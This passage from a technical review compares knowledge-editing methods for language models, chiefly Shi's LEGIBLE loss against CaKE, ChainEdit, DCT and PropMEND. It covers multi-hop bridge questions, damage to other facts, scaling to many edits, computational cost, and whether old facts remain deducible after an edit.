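Shi then compared edited models at that layer. For each model, Shi took the squared distance between its hidden state at the description and the unedited model's state for the new entity, then divided by the squared length of the unedited model's state. For example, if the unedited model's state for Japan were (3, 4) and the edited model's state at the description were (0, 4), the result would be 9/25 = 0.36. LEGIBLE, in the last row, is Shi's own method.

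| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 24 | Distance from the new entity | Closer to the new entity than to the old |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.70 | 23% of questions |
| Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 38% |
| CaKE | 0.82 | 37% |
| LEGIBLE | 0.16 | 100% |

After fine-tuning, the model could state the new fact, but its hidden state was no closer to Japan than before at the point where the second hop needs Japan. On bridge questions, between 25% and 56% of the errors made by fine-tuning and CaKE simply gave the object written by the edit, such as answering "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

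Neither the distance alone nor the correlations with GradSim establish a cause, so Shi replaced the hidden state in the edited models too. When the questions were phrased as incomplete sentences, inserting the new entity's state raised Qwen2.5's bridge accuracy after the various fine-tuning methods from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Conversely, putting the old entity's state back into models edited with LEGIBLE lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

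Shi concludes that the second hop of a fine-tuned model is intact and only the bridge is wrong. The wrong bridge does account for much of the failure, but fine-tuning also seems to damage something the second hop needs, because the same replacement worked better in unedited models. It gave 68% in the unedited Qwen2.5, about 13 points more than in the fine-tuned models, and 57% in the unedited Llama 3, compared with 35–45% after fine-tuning.

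### The LEGIBLE loss

LEGIBLE adds the missing requirement to ordinary fine-tuning. For an edit that gives subject s the new object o, let d(s) be a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena", and let h_t be the hidden state at its last token in layer t. The target e_t(o) is the unedited model's state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan". The new term is

$$\mathcal L_{read}=\frac{\lVert h_t(d(s))-e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

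A second term holds other subjects of the same relation in place. For a set S′ of other people whose citizenship should stay the same, it is

$$\mathcal L_{keep}=\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{s'\in S'}\frac{\lVert h_t(d(s'))-h_t^{0}(d(s'))\rVert^2}{\lVert h_t^{0}(d(s'))\rVert^2}$$

where h⁰ is the hidden state before the edit. The full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{LM}+w\,\big(\mathcal L_{read}+\mathcal L_{keep}\big)$$

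𝓛_LM is the fine-tuning loss on the edit sentence and six paraphrases, and w is 3. The model being edited generates four descriptions of each relation by naming the role of the answer, such as "capital" for "The capital of ... is". Each edit uses three other subjects. The training text contains no multi-hop questions.

The descriptions have to end on a noun phrase. An early version used descriptions such as "the continent where s is located", which pulled the word "located" towards the new entity, and the model then gave "located" as an answer. Shi got higher bridge accuracy by matching the states at layer 24 of Qwen2.5 (62–71%) than at layer 10 (57–59%). The replacement still worked well at layer 10, but the state matched there drifted away again by layer 24.

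MAKE has the related aim of making the edited subject lead to the same next-word predictions as the new object. LEGIBLE matches a hidden state instead, and Shi tested whether this difference matters by changing only the target. On the 213 bridge questions, pulling the description towards the vector that makes the model output "Japan" gave scores of 22–23% across the three models, and pulling it towards the word's input vector gave 25–27%. Using the model's own state with the new fact in its context was little better, at 25–32%. Only states that represent the entity as the model does when it processes the name gave high scores, including one taken from a prompt in which the model was about to copy the name.

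### LEGIBLE compared with other methods

Shi ran several other methods on the same questions, with a separate LoRA adapter for each edit.

- Self-distillation follows Gao and colleagues in training on multi-hop questions that the model writes and answers with the new fact in its context.
- BRACE, a 2026 method by Tang and colleagues, adds the same descriptive phrases to the bridge entity wherever it occurs in the training text, as in "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota".
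- LRSD comes from *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026). It pulls the middle-layer states at the subject's name towards the model's own later-layer states.
- The logit-lens loss trains the bridge state to predict the new object as the next word. Balesni, Korbak and Evans had tried it in 2024, in the study that named the failure the two-hop curse.

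The first four score columns are for Qwen2.5-7B. "Same relation" and "unrelated" give the shares of other facts that the model still answered correctly.

| Method | All two-hop questions | Bridge questions | Same relation | Unrelated | Bridge, Llama-3-8B | Bridge, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | – | 54% | – | – | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 71% | 30% | 42% | 83% | 30% | 30% |
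| CaKE | 75% | 27% | 39% | 82% | 34% | 31% |
| Self-distillation | 70% | 34% | 43% | 79% | 38% | 38% |
| BRACE | 59% | 36% | 48% | 81% | 37% | 36% |
| Logit-lens loss | 72% | 29% | 41% | 82% | 26% | 30% |
| LRSD | 74% | 23% | 16% | 55% | 11% | 25% |
| AlphaEdit | 19% | 53% | 98% | 99% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 83% | 71% | 66% | 92% | 62% | 63% |
| CaKE with LEGIBLE | 87% | 64% | 63% | 90% | 63% | 57% |

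LEGIBLE's lead on bridge questions is too large to be noise. On Qwen2.5, the 95% interval for its score is 65% to 77%, compared with 48% to 61% for the original facts. Only about a quarter of the test questions contained a description used in training word for word, and LEGIBLE did about as well on the rest.

The absolute scores depend on a lenient marking rule, which counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the output for either of two phrasings of the question. A stricter rule required the answer in the first clause and rejected outputs that also named the bridge entity or the old answer. Under that rule, LEGIBLE fell to 50% on Qwen2.5 but still scored above the original facts, which fell to 35%. The other fine-tuning methods in that test fell to at most 20%.

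A model can join facts better after an edit than before, which is surprising. To test whether this comes from how the fact is stored, Shi rewrote true facts that Qwen2.5 already knew. On questions whose second relation was absent from training, accuracy rose from 75% to 89% with LEGIBLE, while fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. All three versions received the same four examples of short answers, so the gain doesn't come merely from teaching the model to be brief. Ordinary training may therefore also store facts in a form that the model can easily state but struggles to use in further reasoning.

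The comparison with individual rival methods is less reliable, because Shi adapted some of them. LRSD kept only 7% of unrelated facts on Llama 3, so that run evidently damaged the whole model, and we can learn little from it about the idea behind LRSD. For self-distillation, Shi describes using about five questions per edit and putting the new fact in the context, but doesn't mention the background story that Gao and colleagues found so helpful. The 34% result is therefore weak evidence against their full procedure.

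LEGIBLE is also clearly weak on locality. After one edit, Qwen2.5 gave wrong answers to a third of the questions it had previously answered correctly about other subjects of the same relation. Llama 3 got more than half of them wrong. If Lena's edit behaved this way, the model would also give the wrong citizenship for many other people. In a development test, raising the number of protected subjects from 3 to 30 increased the share of answers that stayed correct from 64% to 80%, still far below AlphaEdit's 98% in the main test.

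### The source of CaKE's gains

Shi claims that CaKE's gains come entirely from questions whose answer was already in its training text. The bridge scores fit this claim. CaKE was three points below fine-tuning on Qwen2.5, four above it on Llama 3 and one above it on Qwen3, with all three differences within the margin of error. Its four- to seven-point gains on the full set of two-hop questions must therefore come mostly from written-object questions. The results on RippleEdits are similar. On Compositionality II, which consists of written-object questions, CaKE raised accuracy from 76% to 96% on Qwen2.5 and from 79% to 100% on Qwen3, though on only 25 and 33 questions, respectively. On Compositionality I, it was at most three points better than fine-tuning.

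A model may fail to use an answer even when it appears in the training text. Every editor writes "Japan" when it edits Lena's citizenship, yet AlphaEdit still fails when the question describes Lena without naming her. A model that correctly identifies Lena as the founder of Norte and then gives her new citizenship has made a real inference.

It is unclear whether the fine-tuned models do this. Fine-tuning and CaKE both made Qwen2.5 change about 60% of its correct answers about other subjects of the same relation. A model that tends to answer "Japan" to any question about citizenship would give the right answer about Norte's founder without identifying the founder. Asking about a firm founded by someone else would distinguish between the two explanations.

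The claim is also limited to two-hop chains. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Large, CaKE scored slightly lower than LoRA on two-hop questions (37.0% against 39.4%) but higher on three-hop questions (29.4% against 13.4%) and four-hop questions (40.4% against 16.9%). Its advantage comes from the longer chains, which nobody has split into bridge and written-object questions. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that CaKE's practice questions add little or nothing to fine-tuning when the new object is the bridge in a two-hop chain.

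### RippleEdits, new people and a larger model

LEGIBLE's advantage carried over to other tests of bridge questions.

| Test | Model | Fine-tuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RippleEdits, Compositionality I | Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 31% | 63% |
| RippleEdits, Compositionality I | Llama-3-8B | 26% | 29% | 49% |
| RippleEdits, Compositionality I | Qwen3-8B | 28% | 29% | 56% |
| Facts about invented people | Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | – | 41% |
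| Facts about invented people | Llama-3-8B | 17% | – | 49% |
| MQuAKE bridge questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 38% | 42% | 78% |

The test with invented people comes from Balesni, Korbak and Evans. It links each person to a real entity, such as the bridge where she works, and tests whether the model can give a fact it already learned about that entity, such as its city. Each run wrote 20 facts into the model at once. When the question named the real entity, the model scored 66–67%, so LEGIBLE still fell well short of what the model could do.

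The 14-billion-parameter model scored 61% on the original facts. Fine-tuning and CaKE both improved with model size but stayed below 61%. LEGIBLE kept only 56% of the facts with the same relation as the edited one and 78% of the unrelated facts, so editing still damaged other knowledge in the larger model.

A harder test, Controlled RippleEdit, links an invented subject to three real entities and asks about one of them. LEGIBLE raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 8% to 34%, and its accuracy on less familiar types of questions from 4% to 21%.

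Most of these tests kept each edit in its own adapter. When Shi rewrote 213 true facts together in one adapter, accuracy on questions with an unfamiliar second relation rose from 75% to 81%, less than half the gain from rewriting them separately. Like MAKE, LEGIBLE needs a model that already stores information about the new object.

### Faulty writing or missing reasoning

Shi presents these results as a correction to earlier work, which supposedly treated the failure as a lack of reasoning. Shi cites Gao and colleagues' view that updating knowledge is a reasoning problem and groups LRSD with it. LRSD doesn't belong there, because its study traces the failure to knowledge stored in early or late layers that doesn't reach the middle layers, where reasoning takes place. The study calls this "a routing problem, not a capacity one" and reports that moving these representations to other layers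 recovers much of the lost accuracy. The LRSD and LEGIBLE studies both attribute the failure to a mismatch between where a fact is stored and where the model uses it. To fix it, LRSD takes its target from the model's own later layers, while LEGIBLE takes it from the same layer in a sentence that names the entity.

Gao and colleagues' results are harder for Shi to explain. Their multi-hop student did far better on multi-hop questions than a control student that differed only in its training questions. Practice at combining facts clearly helped in that experiment, regardless of how it affected the hidden states.

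The two findings are compatible if training on multi-hop questions changes the bridge state indirectly. To answer who heads the state of which Lena is a citizen, a network has to represent Japan somewhere before it produces the emperor, and training on enough varied questions might force it to do so at the right point. Shi's small version of self-distillation didn't have this effect, but it used only about five questions per edit and a model with less than a quarter of the parameters of Gao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student. Measuring the bridge state in Gao's student would show whether the effect occurs there. If the state is close to the new entity, reasoning data is another way of writing the fact properly. Otherwise, the student has probably learned the answers another way, such as by storing the tested consequences directly.

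*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) offers indirect evidence that how a model stores a fact matters. The researchers gave the answers to known relations arbitrary new labels, so that every European place, for example, went with "crab". They then trained models on some of the places and tested whether the models extended the label to others. Across 70 relations, success depended less on how well the model could recall the original facts than on how easily a simple linear classifier could read them from its hidden states. Within each of eleven models, success correlated with this readability at 0.87 to 0.92. The experiment tests patterns that a model learns from examples, not facts that follow logically from an edit, but it is a second case where a model can state a fact correctly and still be unable to build on it.

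## How much each method recovers and what it costs

The table gives one main result for each method with a measured gain on entailed facts. "Before" is the score of the standard editor named in brackets, taken from the same study. The share recovered is calculated relative to a reference score. For ECBD, the reference is the score with the new fact in the prompt, and in the other rows it is the unedited model's accuracy on the original facts. A dash means the study gives no usable reference.

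| Method | Model | Test | Before | After | Share recovered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT, correlative implications | Llama-2-7B | MQuAKE, 10 edits | 11.1% (MEMIT) | 41.7% | – | Most of the training text isn't strictly implied |
| Distillation on GPT-3.5's continuations | GPT-Neo | ECBD, perplexity (lower is better) | 28.5 (fine-tuning) | 25.3 | 48% | Text from a stronger model for every fact |
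| Distillation on multi-hop questions | Qwen3-32B | MQuAKE | 17.6% (AlphaEdit) | 89.0% | 87% | A story and a set of questions for every edit |
| ICE | Qwen3-32B | MQuAKE | 17.6% (AlphaEdit) | 18.0% | Under 1% | A written context for every edit |
| RULE-KE | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | MQuAKE | 14.3% (MEMIT) | 18.7% | – | 3.9 times as many edits |
| K-Edit | GPT-J | MQuAKE | 8.1% (MEMIT) | 14.5% | 18% | A knowledge graph and templates |
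| ChainEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Logical generalization | 18.6% (MEMIT) | 58.7% | – | One requested edit in ten fails |
| GLAME | GPT-J | CounterFactPlus | 29.7% (ROME) | 33.0% | – | A graph search for every edit |
| MAKE | GPT-J | CounterFactPlus | 25.3% (MEMIT) | 32.8% | – | Copies the model's mistaken associations |
| JNO | Llama 3 8B | Logical generalization | 60.5% (AlphaEdit with derived facts) | 72.1% | – | Lists of neighbouring facts, and some refused edits |
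| IFMET | GPT-J | MQuAKE, step by step | 17.0% (PMET) | 31.0% | 54% | More changes to neighbouring facts |
| CaKE | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MQuAKE | 27.6% (LoRA) | 57.3% | – | Practice questions from another model |
| MCircKE | Qwen2.5-7B | Multi-hop questions | 31.2% (LoRA) | 46.2% | – | A circuit found with the tested chain |
| LEGIBLE | Qwen2.5-7B | MQuAKE bridge questions | 30% (fine-tuning) | 71% | 171% | A third of answers about the same relation lost |

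SEAL, DiSC and Self-Edit are missing because their tests mostly measure whether a model remembers a text. BIRD is missing because it improved only yes/no answers.

Only the two Qwen3-32B rows are directly comparable, because they come from one study that used the same questions for both. GLAME and MAKE were tested on the same model and benchmark, but ROME's score differs by nearly four points between their two studies. JNO's baseline was already given rule-derived facts to write, so its score is close to ChainEdit's final score. ChainEdit's 40-point gain comes from deriving those facts, and JNO's 12-point gain comes from planning how to write them.

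The share recovered also depends on the baseline. LEGIBLE's 171% means that the edited model joined facts better than the unedited one did, but the gap is measured from fine-tuning's score. AlphaEdit scored 53% on the same bridge questions against a reference of 54%, so a method measured from AlphaEdit's score would have almost no gap to recover.

### Damage to the edit and to other facts

A derived edit can spoil the edit it came from. When ChainEdit added derived edits to MEMIT's batch, reliability fell from 99.8% to 90.0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 99.0% to 87.4% on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to edits that share a subject. If the requested edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the derived edit makes Mary her mother. MEMIT computes the key for both at Alice's name, so the two keys are the same or nearly so, but it plans a separate target for each.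 With a shared key k and targets v₁ and v₂, the two edits contribute

$$\lVert Wk-v_1\rVert^2+\lVert Wk-v_2\rVert^2$$

to the loss, and this is smallest at

$$Wk=\tfrac12(v_1+v_2)$$

The model then retrieves a value halfway between the one for "Carol" and the one for "Mary", which may produce neither name.

MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by optimising a single target for all the edits to one subject. The same target can produce both answers because later layers also respond to whether the prompt is about the father or the mother. With MEMIT-Merge, ChainEdit lowered reliability only from 98.8% to 98.2% on Llama and from 99.0% to 96.6% on Qwen. MEMIT-Merge also repaired most of the damage to subject aliasing. On Llama, that score fell by 0.7 points, compared with 9.9 for MEMIT. Fine-tuning and LoRA, which don't compute keys, stayed at 99.9% reliability or higher with ChainEdit.

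The effect on other facts about the subject varies more. The table shows relation specificity on Llama for the original RippleEdits data and two of Dong and colleagues' adapted datasets.

| Editor | Original, alone | With ChainEdit | Filtered, alone | With ChainEdit | In-prompt, alone | With ChainEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 38.0% | 41.9% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 39.7% | 42.2% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 40.1% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 31.5% | 40.9% | 39.4% |
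| LoRA | 45.6% | 48.2% | 45.2% | 45.4% | 46.2% | 49.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 39.8% | 60.2% | 69.3% | 47.5% | 70.3% | 58.9% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that ChainEdit causes no large-scale interference. That is fair for the first three editors, whose scores changed by less than six points, but not for fine-tuning, which lost 22 points on the filtered data and 11 on the in-prompt data. Fine-tuning seems to gain 20 points on the original data, but its starting score there is the doubtful one that nearly duplicates MEMIT-Merge's. If fine-tuning started near 70%, as it did on the other datasets, ChainEdit lowered its score by about ten points there as well.

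The exact size of the 22-point loss is uncertain. Fine-tuning's baseline scores for the filtered data reappear in the results for the replaced dataset, so one set is probably a copy of the other. On Qwen, fine-tuning's scores also fell, from 42.6% to 36.3% on the original data and from 22.6% to 13.7% on the filtered data.

Derived edits are only one source of damage. In JNO's study, a single ordinary edit damaged about two-thirds of the neighbouring facts. LEGIBLE's losses are among facts about other subjects. A locality test that leaves out either neighbouring facts or facts about other subjects can therefore make an editor look safer than it is.

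### Many edits at once

Most of the scores in the opening table come from tests with one or a few edits. Akyürek and colleagues tested DCT with up to 1,000 edits, and its advantage shrank quickly as the number of edits grew.

| MQuAKE, multi-hop accuracy | 10 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | 9.0% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 11.7% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
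| DCT, simple implications | 20.0% | 20.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| DCT, correlative implications | 41.7% | 29.4% | 25.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| DCT, both kinds | 30.0% | 35.6% | 15.6% | 18.9% | 15.4% |
| MeLLo, external memory | 15.3% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 12.1% | 11.4% |

Training on correlative implications alone lost about two-thirds of its accuracy between 10 and 100 edits. At 1,000 edits it was less than a point ahead of MeLLo, which loses little accuracy as edits accumulate. Training on both kinds of implication held up better. The figures for 1,000 edits come from a single run, so they can't be used to reliably rank methods that are only a few points apart.

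The decline has at least two possible causes. Akyürek and colleagues describe a single rank-8 LoRA configuration for all their experiments, so an adapter of the same small size apparently had to hold the consequences of 10 edits or of 1,000. One edit may also contradict the implications of another. Suppose one edit makes Lena Japanese and another gives Japan a new head of state. DCT generates implications from each edit separately, so it would train the model to name the emperor as Lena's head of state, which the second edit has made false. The number of pairs that could conflict grows roughly with the square of the number of edits. Nobody has tested whether a larger adapter or a check across edits would prevent the decline.

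ChainEdit declined much less. Dong and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with batches of 2 to 100 requested edits.

| Editor | Score | Batch of 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT-Merge alone | Logical generalization | 22.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 21.9% |
| MEMIT-Merge with ChainEdit | Logical generalization | 61.0% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 52.1% |
| MEMIT-Merge alone | Reliability | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
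| MEMIT-Merge with ChainEdit | Reliability | 97.6% | 96.8% | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| Fine-tuning with ChainEdit | Logical generalization | 58.3% | 53.2% | 52.4% | 50.7% |

The gain over MEMIT-Merge alone shrank from 39 points to 30. Reliability fell by six points with ChainEdit and by one point without it, although Dong and colleagues report no significant change. The likely reason is that adding the derived edits to a batch of 100 requested edits produces many more than 100 changes. With fine-tuning, ChainEdit also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. At a batch size of 50, it lowered relation specificity from 28.3% to 18.6% and preservation from 26.3% to 17.8%. At 100, it lowered preservation from 24.4% to 11.6%.

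The contrast with DCT doesn't prove that rules scale better than generated text, because the tests measure different things. Logical generalization mostly tests single facts that ChainEdit has written into the model, while MQuAKE requires the model to combine several facts. When Cheng and colleagues applied all their benchmark's edits at once, MEMIT scored only about 1% even with RULE-KE's derived facts.

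Passages that only add knowledge seem easier to combine. When Zweiger and colleagues trained on 200 passages in one run, SEAL scored 43.8%, compared with 47.0% for one passage at a time. The passages didn't have to replace old answers, and the questions mostly tested recall, so we can't infer much from this result about 200 conflicting edits.

### Computation and data

A standard editor needs only the new fact. In Akyürek and colleagues' configuration, MEMIT took 25 gradient steps per edit, all on a single vector. With DCT's correlative prompt, the model generates five related facts and then five implications, and it has to turn each implication into a question before training starts. Training on the edit and five implications for 30 epochs, four examples at a time, would take 6 × 30 / 4 = 45 steps per edit, or 45,000 for 1,000 edits. Distillation also requires running the teacher over the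 same text.

Rule-based methods need more preparation. ChainEdit's language model had to evaluate 3,120 candidate rules once, before any editing. Each edit then takes one query for every missing entity and one more change to the weights for every derived fact. GLAME needs no comparable preparation, but it has to search Wikidata for every edit.

SEAL's preparation takes the most computation because every reward requires training a model. A reward based on human preferences usually needs one pass through a network, whereas Zweiger and colleagues needed 30 to 45 seconds to fine-tune and test the model on each self-edit. They ran two rounds of about six hours each on two H100 processors, or about 24 processor-hours in total. That is about 432 processor-seconds per passage for 200 passages, and less than 9 for 10,000. The preparation is therefore worthwhile only for someone with a steady supply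 of new text. Even then, the model still has to write implications for each passage and train on them, and asking an unprepared model for "a long list" had achieved more than both rounds of preparation.

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, accept a large cost in advance to make each edit cheap. MEND rewards its editing network when the edited model answers paraphrases, whereas PropMEND rewards the network when the edited model answers questions about the fact's consequences. For a new fact with P such questions, the main term of its training loss is

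$$\mathcal L_e=-\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde W}(a_i\mid q_i)$$

where W̃ stands for the weights after the edit. A second term penalises changed answers to unrelated questions. Once trained, the network needs no generated text, rules or graph. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 50 edits and their test questions took 102 seconds longer than the questions alone, compared with 1,059 seconds for MEMIT, which had to write each story as three separate facts. But the training transfers poorly. Liu and colleagues built Controlled RippleEdit, whose stories link an invented person or company to three real entities, and held back some entities and relations from training.

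| Test questions | MEMIT | PropMEND | PropMEND, larger | Story in the prompt | Share recovered by PropMEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities and relations from training | 16.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% | 102% |
| New entities | 16.1% | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% | 43% |
| New relations | 13.9% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% | 43% |
| New entities and new relations | 9.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% | 19% |

The larger version has 3.4 billion parameters instead of 163 million and trained on 30,000 stories instead of 4,000, yet it scored no higher on the last row. It scored 98.5% on the first row, far above the score with the story in the prompt, which suggests that the network partly learned the answers. The dataset has only 189 entities and 38 relations, so the same currencies and capitals recur across stories. PropMEND is therefore a good choice for a narrow, repetitive stream of edits, such as changes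 of office-holders, but a weak one for edits nobody foresaw. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time and noticed that the edited models tended to get worse at writing longer answers.

### Old facts that remain deducible

The tests so far measure whether the new consequences are in place, but an edit can also leave intact facts that imply the old answer. *THINKEVAL* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. If the model still places Harry in Gryffindor, and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, anyone can recover his old school with two questions. Baser and colleagues call an edit deep, up to n steps, if no chain of n or fewer such questions leads back to the old fact.

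The KnowGIC benchmark has 558 chains of linked facts for 21 edits. Each chain has one to five steps, and 100 of the chains are about Harry Potter. The chains come from prompting a model to reason aloud about a fact, splitting its reasoning into triples, and repeating the process on the new triples. People remove false triples and add missing ones.

For a chain S of n steps, let p_j be the probability that the model's answer at step j contains the original object, measured before the edit, and p′_j the same probability afterwards. The strength of the chain that survives is

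$$\rho_S=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

If the model named Gryffindor in all its answers before the edit and in four of five afterwards, and always placed Gryffindor at Hogwarts, then ρ is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Indirect fact recovery is the average of ρ over all chains that worked before the edit, weighted by 1/√n so that shorter chains count for more. A second score, connected knowledge preservation, averages p′/p over single facts about subjects other than the edited one. The edit should not change these facts.

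The table gives both scores for five editors. RECT and PRUNE are locate-then-edit variants that restrain the weight change.

| Editor | Edit succeeds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Old fact recoverable | Connected facts kept | Edit succeeds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Old fact recoverable | Connected facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 90.5% | 0.55 | 0.91 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| MEMIT | 85.7% | 0.56 | 0.88 | 95.2% | 0.53 | 0.91 |
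| RECT | 71.4% | 0.50 | 0.87 | 95.2% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| PRUNE | 81.0% | 0.19 | 0.59 | 66.7% | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| ROME | 81.0% | 0.14 | 0.65 | 85.7% | 0.24 | 0.67 |

After AlphaEdit changed Harry's school, Llama always named Ilvermorny when asked directly, but 80 of the 100 chains back to Hogwarts still worked at least some of the time. Two-step chains kept 0.81 of their strength and five-step chains kept 0.40. Small differences between editors mean little because there were only 21 edits and a single run.

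An editor can get a low recovery score by destroying knowledge, so a low score isn't necessarily good. A two-step chain has one link about the edited subject and one about something else. On Llama, ROME's two-step chains kept 0.125 of their strength, while facts about other subjects kept 0.655. Dividing the first number by the second gives a rough estimate of 0.19 for facts about the edited subject, compared with 0.65 for AlphaEdit. ROME apparently erased most of the model's knowledge about Harry, whether or not it related to his school. Neither score gets worse when this happens, because an editor that erased all knowledge of Harry would break every chain at its first link and leave the connected facts untouched.

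The chains also vary in how strongly they support the old fact. Baser and colleagues count any path through the graph from the subject to the old object as implying some relation between them. The path through Gryffindor is strong evidence of the subject's school, but a path through a friend's school would be weak evidence. The evaluation also tests one link at a time, so it measures whether someone could assemble the old fact from the model's answers, not whether the model would do so unprompted.

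Baser and colleagues didn't test any method designed for propagation, and most such methods don't appear to address the problem. Some of ChainEdit's rules could leave it in place. Dong and colleagues turn the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse into one template for edits to the father and one for edits to the spouse, but none for edits to the mother. If a later edit changes Alice's mother from Mary back to Rose, this rule leaves Carol as her father and Mary as Carol's spouse, and those two facts still imply that Mary is her mother. K-Edit and GLAME use only facts that lead out from the new object, so they would add knowledge about Ilvermorny but not reach the fact that Harry is in Gryffindor. A background story of the kind Gao and colleagues gave their teacher could resolve the conflict by saying that Harry left his house when he changed schools, but nobody has measured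 whether a student trained on such a story stops placing him in Gryffindor.
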